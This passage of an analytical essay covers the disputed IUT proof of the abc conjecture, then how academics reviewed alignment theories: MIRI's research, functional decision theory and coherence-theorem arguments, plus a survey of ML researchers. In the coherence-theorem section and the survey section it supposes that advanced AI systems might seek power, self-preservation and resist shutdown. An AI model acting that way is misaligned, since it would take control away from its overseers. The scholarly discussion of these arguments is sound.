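The four preprints, ending with *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory IV* (2012), ran to about 500 pages. O'Neil thought the earlier papers behind them came to thousands of pages, though later accounts estimate that a reader needs only about 500 of those. Readers could not easily tell which pages they needed. Conrad explains that Mochizuki had motivated a central notion with an older theory that the proof never uses, and had developed the notion in far more generality than the proof needs. Mochizuki said so in a short note on his web page, but someone working alone could miss it and spend months on the wrong material.

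Many specialists tried to read the proof early on but gave up, having spent time on it and gained nothing. Conrad blames the papers' rapid succession of definitions, unfamiliar notation and lack of nearby examples. Mochizuki preferred not to travel to lecture, but he answered questions by email and welcomed visitors to Kyoto. He also corrected at least one mistake.

O'Neil thought credit was part of the problem. She wrote in the comments on her post that experts could be proving their own theorems and were unwilling to give up months or years to become a footnote. Several people had told her they would study the papers but had since changed their minds. She proposed that anyone who rewrote the proof in normal language should share the credit equally, in a "Mochizuki and M Theorem". Other commenters doubted that this would happen, since several people had worked hard to complete Perelman's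 proof of the Poincaré conjecture and only he was offered the prize.

One commenter, who signed as "abc", did not care about credit but feared spending a huge amount of time on something that might collapse on page 472 and leave nothing useful behind. Experts had seen very early that Wiles's method would prove something important even if it failed to reach Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody could see a similar benefit in IUT if the proof failed. In terms of the threshold model, readers faced a large t and had no assurance of gaining anything if p turned out to be low.

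### Oxford, December 2015

The Clay Mathematics Institute and the Mathematical Institute at Oxford tried to divide the work by inviting experts from across arithmetic geometry to a week-long workshop. Wiles, Faltings and several other leading figures came. The organisers hoped a group could find the main ideas where individuals had given up, and did not ask for a verdict.

Many senior people were reluctant to speak, and Conrad says it took some courage to lecture on a subject without knowing where it would fit into the theory. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, gave two of the most useful lectures. In his slides, *The étale theta function of S. Mochizuki* (2015), Kedlaya warned the audience not to infer any true understanding of IUT. He acknowledged support from the US National Science Foundation, his university and a Guggenheim Fellowship, so funders were paying for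 some of this effort.

Kedlaya explained how Mochizuki's earlier results make it possible to encode everything relevant to Szpiro's conjecture in the new symmetry data. The audience then waited to learn what one could do with the encoded information, but they didn't find out. In the last two days the speakers turned to the IUT papers, and Conrad says that everyone without previous experience of the theory got totally lost. The audience kept asking for an interesting example of two isomorphic objects that had to be treated as distinct. After a while the speakers replied that they had already given examples.

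Mochizuki's method had no special case that could serve as a short preliminary test. During a video call, someone asked him whether a simpler version would prove a weaker inequality. He knew of none and said that his approach seemed to be "all or nothing". Readers also could not try the method on ordinary whole numbers, because it applies directly only to curves over much larger number systems.

The participants left with a better overview of the background. The speakers had also shown them lists of how many hours people had spent learning the theory. Conrad thought these irrelevant, since mathematicians "are convinced by the force of ideas, not by the passage of time".

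### Scholze and Stix in Kyoto

In a December 2017 blog discussion quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), Conrad observed that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for the proof. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago added that mathematicians were very reluctant to say there was a problem because they could not point to a definite error.

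Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt were willing to say that the proof was flawed. Scholze was already one of the best-known mathematicians of his generation and received a Fields Medal in August 2018. Stix is an expert in anabelian geometry. In March 2018 they spent a week at RIMS in discussion with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi, after a great deal of reading. They could expect some credit for being the first to identify a specific fault in such a prominent claim, but neither needed it for his career. A young mathematician would have risked more, because people might have remembered them for a mistaken accusation against Mochizuki.

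Scholze and Stix, in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, concluded "that there is no proof", and that small changes would not rescue the strategy. They located the problem in Mochizuki's argument for Corollary 3.12. In their simplified version of the theory, they tried to identify all the copies of the real numbers consistently, and found that the scales did not match. Correcting the mismatch left an inequality with no content.

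Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified away the parts that make the theory work, and he has kept to this view. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he complains that they never proved that their version is logically related to his, and only expressed confidence that restoring the details would not change the conclusion. He also says that they refused many offers to continue the discussion and never published their manuscript in a journal. In *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* (2018), Woit thought that Mochizuki's original reply did not effectively answer the objection, though he described this as a non-expert opinion.

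Mochizuki still maintains that critics of IUT have misunderstood it, but disputes over errors usually end much sooner. In a comment on Woit's 2025 post, a mathematician who signs as DL described pointing out eight to ten serious mistakes in other people's papers over a decade. Typically the author thought for a couple of days that DL had misunderstood, then admitted a gap, spent a few months trying to fill it and withdrew the claim if that failed.

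### Publication

In April 2020 RIMS announced that its own journal had accepted the four papers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but did not handle his own submission. Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist who has long promoted the theory, says in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* that the decision was made by a specially appointed group of editors, including Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, a leading expert in anabelian geometry. Fesenko defends the choice of journal by saying that 90 per cent of the world's experts in anabelian geometry work in Japan.

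That is a fair reason for using Japanese referees, but it doesn't explain why they accepted the step that Scholze and Stix had rejected. Woit wrote in *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture* (2020) that he had heard the editors knew of the objections and did not intend to release any information about how they had dealt with them. If the referees found an answer, they did a great deal of valuable work. Because their reports are confidential, they got no public credit for it, and other mathematicians could not use it.

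The papers appeared in March 2021 and changed few minds. Woit's *Latest on abc* (2020) reports that when the journal accepted them, Kedlaya said the community's opinion had changed little since 2018, and Scholze said his own judgement was exactly the same. Scholze then reviewed the published papers and wrote that the argument for Corollary 3.12 "is not a proof" (the review is reproduced in the Physics Forums thread *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*). A mathematician could now cite a refereed journal for the abc conjecture, but would have had trouble persuading most number theorists that it was a theorem.

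### Joshi's repair

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona tried to rebuild the theory in terms that more people could follow, as O'Neil had hoped someone would. Joshi (2024) announced in a preprint marked as work in progress that he had completed Mochizuki's proof. The proof has to compare and average quantities from many versions of arithmetic, which Mochizuki calls arithmetic holomorphic structures. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki never properly established that there is more than one of these, and that Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that there could not be more than one.

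If Joshi is right, he could claim a large share of the credit for a famous theorem. So far, he is mostly unpopular with both sides. Mochizuki compares Joshi's preprints to the "hallucinations" of ChatGPT and says that Joshi, though a professional mathematician, has published no research in the two relevant fields. Scholze also rejects the repair. Woit wrote in 2025 that every expert he had asked was pessimistic about it. He saw no point in non-experts discussing it until someone other than Joshi had gone through the argument, was convinced and could explain it.

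This policy is harsh on Joshi, but it is hard to fault outsiders for following it. His proposal is itself a new framework, and anyone checking it would need to know both IUT and the separate theory he uses to repair it. That leaves his claim with even fewer potential readers than Mochizuki's had, since the people who know IUT best think he has misunderstood it and most others have decided to stop spending time on the subject.

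### A million dollars for a flaw

In July 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, the founder of the Japanese media company Dwango, offered a million dollars to the first person to publish a paper showing an inherent flaw in IUT. There were also smaller annual prizes for papers that develop the theory. The reward for a refutation was about 400 times the largest bonus in the ERROR project and far more than anyone normally gets for checking a proof.

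Most mathematicians with the skill to compete for the million-dollar prize thought that Scholze and Stix had already found a flaw in the proof, without being paid. That left few undecided experts whom the money should tempt. The prize also requires publication, so a journal would have to find referees willing to learn the theory, and they would get no share of the money.

The terms also suit some kinds of error better than others. A single counterexample is enough to show that a theorem is false, but nobody expects one to the abc conjecture. It is harder to show that a missing argument is an inherent flaw, because the author can always say that the critic has failed to understand the proof. In a comment on Woit's 2025 post, the mathematician Timothy Chow similarly wrote that unless the conjecture itself is false, nobody can formally prove that a person who claims to have a proof is bluffing.

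### Who owes the work?

O'Neil argued in 2012 that the claimant is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who may be generous enough to help but are not obliged to. In her view, a proof is a social construct, and an argument that has convinced only its author is not yet a proof, even if every line is correct.

Taken literally, this makes whether an argument is a proof depend too much on its audience. Heegner's argument was essentially right in 1952, and it would be odd to say that it became a proof in 1967 because Birch and others had read Weber. An audience could also keep any argument from counting as a proof by ignoring it. Mochizuki has answered emails, received visitors and helped to produce a series of surveys, which is more than many authors do.

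Her position is much stronger as a rule about who should do the explaining, because an author who doesn't do it creates research debt for every reader. The author also knows which earlier papers matter. Conrad left Oxford with the same view. He said he had explained the point of sheaf theory, another notoriously abstract subject, to an analyst in 20 minutes during a tea break. He did not expect IUT to be that easy, but thought that people who understood it and offered no instructive examples "are not trying hard enough".

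Mochizuki and Fesenko think the burden is on critics to study the theory properly before judging it. Mochizuki cites the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce new theorems only when they believe they can supply full details in good time, so that they don't needlessly block other people's research. He applies this to Scholze and Stix, who in his view have asserted something about IUT without proving it.

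Mochizuki is right that critics should give reasons, but how much they have to show depends on what they claim. A critic who says that a paper doesn't justify a particular step only has to identify the step and ask for the argument. Nick Katz did only this with Wiles's proof, and it was then up to Wiles to find the argument. But saying that no argument could work is a mathematical claim, and a critic who makes it should prove it. Scholze and Stix said that Mochizuki's papers didn't justify a particular step, and went some way towards saying that no argument could.

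The code of practice also applies to Mochizuki, who announced a theorem in 2012 and is still being asked for details. His rule has a further weakness if he counts people as having studied the theory properly only when they agree with him, because no amount of study would then entitle a critic to say that the proof has a gap. He describes IUT as well understood by quite a number of mathematicians and verified countless times. Yet when capable readers come to Kyoto, work through the argument with him and remain unconvinced, he concludes that they misunderstood it.

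The dispute lacked a group of skilled readers willing to spend as long as it took, with an expert from Mochizuki's side to teach them.

### Project LANA

On 31 March 2026 ZEN University, a Japanese online university, announced that it had been supporting such a group in private since the autumn of 2023. The group, Project LANA (short for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry"), belongs to the university's ZEN Mathematics Center. Kawakami, who had offered a million dollars for a flaw in the proof, was also helping to pay for this neutral examination.

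The project has five core members and about seven junior ones, according to ZEN Mathematics Center (2026). Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University leads it. Johan Commelin of Utrecht and Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's by computer. The other two are Kedlaya, who had lectured at Oxford in 2015, and Hoshi, who had sat beside Mochizuki in the 2018 discussions. After the Liquid Tensor Experiment, people asked Commelin whether Lean should be used to check IUT, and he said it should be used only if experts in the theory were involved.

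The twelve members began full-scale work in September 2024 and met for intensive sessions in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Even if each gave the project only a tenth of their time, together they would have put in more than two person-years by July 2026, far more than any ordinary referee. Their other goal is to formalize the main theorems of anabelian geometry in Lean, which will produce a useful library even if IUT fails. The junior members therefore did not have to risk years of their careers on one disputed corollary.

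In the members' statements in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Kedlaya says that if the project reaches a positive conclusion about IUT, he is "prepared to expend social capital" to bring it to mainstream researchers in arithmetic geometry. The offer implies that he expected colleagues not to accept the team's verdict just because the team had done the reading. Somebody they trusted would have to use up some of that trust to make them listen. He would need to use much less of it for a negative verdict, because most of them already believe IUT fails.

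Hoshi's job was to explain the theory, and one of his main aims was to get the others to understand how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. He spent more than a year repeating and reorganising his explanations, but in March he admitted with regret that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall there". Conrad's complaint that people who understood IUT were not trying hard enough to explain it can hardly apply to Hoshi, and Mochizuki can't easily say that these listeners refused to study.

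The members published an interim report on 17 July 2026. They were still stuck, but could now describe the problem. According to the summary of the report in ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the original papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the size of the same object, called the q-pilot, are "tautologically equivalent", or how to identify one of the algorithm's several possible outputs with the input data. In the simplified example, this identification is the claim that the object of size −h is one of the possible outputs, and the inequality does not follow without it.

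The project is still suspending judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture. Its members accept that there may be a mathematical gap, but say they may instead not yet understand the theory deeply enough. They plan to refine the open points until they can state them in Lean, and to keep talking to Mochizuki.

The LANA members also examined Scholze and Stix's 2018 objection and disagreed with part of it. Wolfgang Keller quoted the relevant passages in a comment on Woit's post *Various and Sundry*. Scholze and Stix had drawn a diagram of identifications between copies of the real numbers and shown that going around it changes the scale. The LANA members agree with this. They also agree that correcting the change would introduce a factor of about ℓ², where ℓ is a prime number used in the construction, which would make the resulting inequality too weak to prove the abc conjecture.

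But they don't think Mochizuki's argument has to go round the diagram. As they read it, he compares two quantities on the same side of the link between the copies, so the mismatch does not by itself show a defect in his strategy. On their analysis, the argument depends entirely on a compatibility condition, (9-1) in the report, which they call "not manifestly false" and say they cannot prove. Kedlaya had decided before joining that the apparent inconsistency in IUT resulted from a miscommunication.

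### Does the LANA report confirm the 2018 gap?

Woit thought the outcome was predictable. He believed the LANA members had found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix said there was a problem, though they called it a "wall". Mochizuki asserts that two different things are the same, and no one, including him, has given the team an argument for this. Woit concluded that the journal had published a proof with a gap and that its refereeing had failed.

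He is plainly right about where the problem is. Two experts in 2018 and a larger team in 2026 got stuck at the same step, each after talking directly with Mochizuki or Hoshi. This matters more than the diagram to anyone who wants to use the abc conjecture. A published proof should contain an argument for its central inequality, and a dozen people who spent most of two years looking for one, with expert help, did not find it.

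Keller objected that the two groups give different reasons for the failure. Woit answered that this changed nothing, since Scholze and Stix had never claimed to prove that the gap could not be filled. This understates their position. Scholze and Stix wrote in their report that small modifications would not save the strategy, and in 2020 Scholze wrote on Woit's blog that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". If the LANA members are right about the diagram, nobody has yet justified that stronger statement.

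Kedlaya says that efforts to understand IUT stalled after 2018 partly because progress was slow and partly because people widely believed that Scholze and Stix had found a fundamental inconsistency. The efforts might have stalled without that belief, but if Scholze and Stix had reported only that "we have found no argument for this step", mathematicians would have had more reason to keep looking.

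Woit does not find it remotely plausible that Mochizuki has a valid proof that all these people have failed to understand. He adds that he is not an expert and no longer consults those who are, because they started telling him long ago that the subject was a waste of time and that others should stop engaging with it too. Their attitude is reasonable for people with their own research to do, but it means that the current expert consensus comes largely from people who stopped looking at the subject years ago, and that few of them are likely to work through the LANA report.

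By late August 2026, weeks after the report, most experts still considered the conjecture open and hardly any would discuss it, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. Mochizuki has meanwhile started his own Lean project with Hoshi and others. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents skeletal code for the disputed step and stresses the value of such code for communication as well as verification.

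### Using the theory without the theorem

Some mathematicians study IUT without much caring whether it proves the abc conjecture. Boyd found several after two years of talking to people at RIMS. They come mostly from anabelian geometry and neighbouring subjects, and are interested in the techniques, which Mochizuki calls algorithms, for reconstructing objects from their symmetries. These techniques predate the abc proof, and Boyd thinks people could separate them from the disputed set-up. Mochizuki has said on record that he is not particularly interested in the abc conjecture.

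A specialist like this reads for different reasons than someone who wants the theorem. The vocabulary is partly familiar, so the reading takes less time, and a technique can be useful even if Corollary 3.12 is never proved. Reading for these reasons does not make someone a supporter of the proof. Boyd's article mentions that Stix is collaborating with people close to RIMS, but a commenter on Woit's post pointed out that this is no argument for IUT.

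Boyd hoped that both sides could put the abc dispute aside and develop whatever is valuable in the geometry. Mochizuki had cooperated with Boyd's interviews but was furious that the resulting article endorsed much of the 2018 criticism. He called it irresponsible amateur journalism, pointed out that Boyd had no doctorate, and accused him of betrayal. Part of his mathematical complaint was that Boyd treated the contradiction as built into the theory, and the LANA members' analysis later gave Mochizuki some support on that narrow point.

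Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician who has worked in Kyoto since 2019, is trying something similar from inside the field. He finds many of IUT's concepts helpful, but wants to discuss approaches outside the disputed theory with more colleagues. He is organising an international research year in 2027 and 2028 to bring them together. He told Spektrum that the difficulty is social as well as mathematical.

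## How academics outside alignment research judged its theories

Alignment theories don't belong to a single discipline. The academics best placed to check one may be philosophers, economists or computer scientists, and they may not share its authors' view of what question it is meant to answer. The mathematicians who dispute Mochizuki's proof, by contrast, at least agree on what a proof has to do. Some academics have still read alignment theories closely, often because somebody asked or paid them to.

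### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which ran a highly theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. It asked MIRI for some of its best recent work and received five results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to verify. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

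Open Philanthropy commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review papers from MIRI, and used their reports to help judge how much progress MIRI had made. It relied on its own people, rather than the outside reviewers, to judge whether the research would make advanced AI safer. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, considered both questions. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme and its relevance.

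Reviewers of both kinds found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was the paper on self-reference, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, especially if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It recommended a grant partly because it thought MIRI's senior staff deserved something for the large amount of time they had spent on the review.

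MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, their unfavourable reviews are weak evidence that the work was poor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that good work has an 80 per cent chance of leaving a reviewer unimpressed and poor work a 95 per cent chance. Someone who thought the work equally likely to be good or poor should then lower the chance that it is good from 50 to about 46 per cent after one unfavourable review. A favourable review would be much stronger evidence, because good work would receive one four times as often as poor work. If MIRI's prediction was right, it also means that hardly anyone could recognise the value of its research in the time people normally give to checking.

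The fifth result, logical induction, is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It was still confidential in 2016, so only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation later reviewed it very positively. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), this review was one of the main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The other was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. In 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the advice of a separate committee, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

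After the 2017 review, the balance of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was useful, but it saw a stronger case that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The favourable reviewer was already interested in AI safety, and so may have understood the purpose of the work better than others or simply been more inclined to like it. The same uncertainty applies to Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

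### Functional decision theory

Philosophers were better prepared to judge another of MIRI's ideas because it belongs to decision theory, which they already study. Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when the results are uncertain. Under causal decision theory, the agent picks the act expected to cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, it picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third approach. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results, taking into account everywhere that function is computed, including in the mind of anyone who predicts the agent's choice by modelling how it reasons.

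Functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory when a player can see what a predictor has done. In one example, there are two transparent boxes, and the left one contains $1,000. The right one contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory take both boxes, because whatever they see, doing so gets them $1,000 more than taking the right one alone. A follower of functional decision theory takes only the right box, even if they can see that it is empty. Yet players who always do this receive $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for players who always take both.

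In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explained why a journal had turned down Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had refereed it and recommended letting them resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory was having trouble gaining acceptance among academics.

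Schwarz disagreed with the theory but judged the paper separately. "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers," he wrote. He thought a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and that this one did only the first. For example, it did not mention similar proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and it treated both standard theories as discredited by cases that their defenders had already answered. He denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

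Schwarz's main technical objection was that, to compare its options, the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not actually have. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the agent supposes that the function's output is "take both boxes", it could derive that the right box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares needed another way to reason about such suppositions, and acknowledged that finding one was an open problem. Schwarz thought these contradictions also undermined their claim that they could easily adapt a theorem by James Joyce that underpins causal decision theory, because the theorem requires the agent's probabilities to stay consistent.

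Schwarz also questioned whether people who follow functional decision theory do better. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under the theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they predict will refuse. Schwarz called this advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed, but admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He accepted that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed the theory. But he argued that an engineer could get much the same benefit by building an agent that follows causal decision theory and either has enough pride to resist blackmail or cares about other people.

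The philosopher Will MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), made the problem more vivid with a case called Bomb. A player must choose between two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn the player to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there after predicting that the player would choose the right box. The player will never meet another predictor or another person. Under functional decision theory, the player should take the left box. MacAskill thought people should, under any plausible theory, choose the better outcome when they know for certain what each choice will bring.

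MacAskill also argued that it is often unclear what the theory recommends. A predictor might rely on nationality, having noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The prediction may be just as accurate, but the case for taking one box disappears because the predictor isn't modelling the player's reasoning. Even when a predictor does run a model of the player, someone has to decide whether the two are running the same function. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only on the answers where ours doesn't. The two calculators are doing the same sum if the sign means the opposite there, and different sums if it doesn't. He saw no deeper fact that could decide between these descriptions.

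Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because functional decision theory was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories. A related theory, updateless decision theory, has a clearer standard, which is to judge a whole policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. In Bomb, a policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. By that standard, taking the left box is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski thought that a decision problem should always explain how people end up in it, so that one can work out these earlier probabilities. MacAskill's view was that a person looking at the bomb no longer has any reason to care about those probabilities.

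Some of the other exchanges were productive. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that if predictors are perfect, nobody blackmails a person who would refuse, so the cases where the theory does badly are impossible. Schwarz answered that the predictors in his examples are very reliable but not perfect. Another commenter, replying to MacAskill, pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the player saw. If the simulated player saw no bomb, a real player who sees one can take the right box without departing from updateless decision theory.

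*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals. It offered new counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory and presented a version of functional decision theory as a solution to them. Schwarz had thought the earlier paper could probably be published too, after a few more rounds of revision. Refereeing therefore did not keep the theory out of academic philosophy, but publication did not persuade many philosophers.

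The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that, by June 2026, no academic decision theorists held the theory. An earlier version of the post had mistakenly counted Levinstein as a supporter. The claim is a critic's impression, not a survey result. A commenter on LessWrong objected that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies and other organisations outside universities, and that a significant share of them accept some form of the theory, but the commenter gave no names or figures.

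*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an academic paper, names only the causal and evidential theories as particularly influential. The criticism seems to have had little effect on the forums. In March 2025, LessWrong's *Functional Decision Theory* page still stated without qualification that the theory "outperforms" both rivals, even though Schwarz and MacAskill had each argued that this depends on how one measures performance.

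The two sides may be answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) calls the debate an impasse and quotes Christiano's view that it comes partly from a disagreement about what decision theory is for. Philosophers usually ask which choice is rational for someone in a given situation. Many alignment researchers want to know how to build an agent that will do well when others can predict it. The post suggests renaming the second project "commitment theory", because agents that follow such a theory do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. The philosopher Christopher Meacham had already developed a very similar idea, cohesive decision theory. Academic philosophers have given a fairly clear verdict on functional decision theory as an account of rational choice, but that verdict doesn't show whether the theory is a good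 design for an AI system.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Another argument from alignment research relied on mathematics that was already well known. Its first premise was that certain theorems show that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the option with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise was that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies. If both premises are true, these systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility. Many writers then argued that such systems would probably seek power and resist being switched off.

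In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that alignment writers had cited and found that none of them supported the first premise. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, but the theorem is not about dominated strategies. Others, known as Dutch book arguments, show that some agents can be led into guaranteed losses, but they limit only what an agent may believe. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences meet completeness, one of the four conditions.

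Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley pointed out that an agent may do neither. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. If they had been indifferent, they would now prefer the egg with the dollar. An agent with such gaps in its preferences cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

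Philosophers have tried to show that such gaps leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent has the egg and the dollar. It may swap them for the album, since it prefers neither to the other, and may then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley answered that the agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This violates none of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. If it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, the rule protects it from every trap of this kind.

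Several replies were about the title. One commenter said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, and compared the post to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems just because their assumptions might not hold. The commenter also said that hardly anyone believed the strong claim Thornley was attacking. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weak claim, that such an agent will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. His appendix quotes more than a dozen papers and posts, and several of them make a very similar claim.

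Other commenters tested the argument itself. Charlie Steiner suggested that an agent that keeps to its past choices will look from the outside as if its preferences are complete. Someone replying to a similar comment accepted that this would be true after enough choices of different kinds, but said the agent might take a very long time to make them, or never do so. Another commenter found a flaw in Thornley's rule. If an agent turns down $50 for a gamble, loses, and is then offered $49, the rule forbids taking the money, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley agreed and changed the rule so that it applies only if the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since the earlier choice.

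Thornley's criticism of the premise has held up reasonably well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says coherence arguments are weaker than alignment writers have often assumed. It also cites Petersen, who developed a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from this kind of exploitation. *Absolutist AI* (2023) cites Thornley and calls the status of the arguments unclear. People on the forums looked for a result that could support the premise. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

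Alignment writers could still be right about how advanced systems will behave. Thornley showed that a premise lacked the proof people claimed for it, much as Heawood showed that Kempe had not proved the four colour theorem. Training might still push systems towards maximising expected utility for reasons unrelated to these theorems, and several commenters thought it would. But some researchers have since treated incomplete preferences as worth building into AI. Thornley himself proposed them in 2024 as a way to keep systems from resisting shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises current training methods for making people choose between options they may be unable to compare.

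The difficulty of the material probably does not explain the long delay. Thornley wrote that the error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, although anyone could have found it by looking up the theorems. Critics had challenged other parts of the argument in the meantime. In 2018, for example, Rohin Shah denied that maximising expected utility makes an agent pursue goals in any worrying sense. But the theorems had famous names attached, and most people presumably assumed that somebody had checked them. Yudkowsky also discouraged a purely formal test. In a discussion that Thornley quotes, he said that to understand utility as he did, people would need "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". A reader who checked the theorems and disagreed could therefore always be told that they had not done enough exercises. Mochizuki made a similar complaint about his critics.

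### What machine-learning researchers know about the arguments

Some machine-learning researchers have answered surveys about alignment theories, though most have never reviewed one. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and asking what they thought of them. Gates found that the experts preferred material that machine-learning researchers had written for one another, with more technical detail and less philosophy.

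Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used 42 of those interviews to write a list of common objections, then emailed a survey to 1,090 people. He received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Roughly ten came from AI safety researchers, many of whom he had reached through a safety fellowship. Asked about instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal would lead an AI system to seek resources and self-preservation, only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that just 21 per cent had heard of it, but its tables show that this is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

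Those figures look less striking beside the figures for other terms in the survey. Markov random fields are a standard tool in machine learning, yet about 41 per cent of respondents had never heard of them or knew only the name. Some respondents may also have known the argument about self-preservation but not its technical name, since 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

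Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample would also strengthen the correlation by themselves.

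Field's reading experiment is a better test, because he assigned the texts at random. Each participant read a short passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner about the dangers of technology, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Afterwards their opinions had shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

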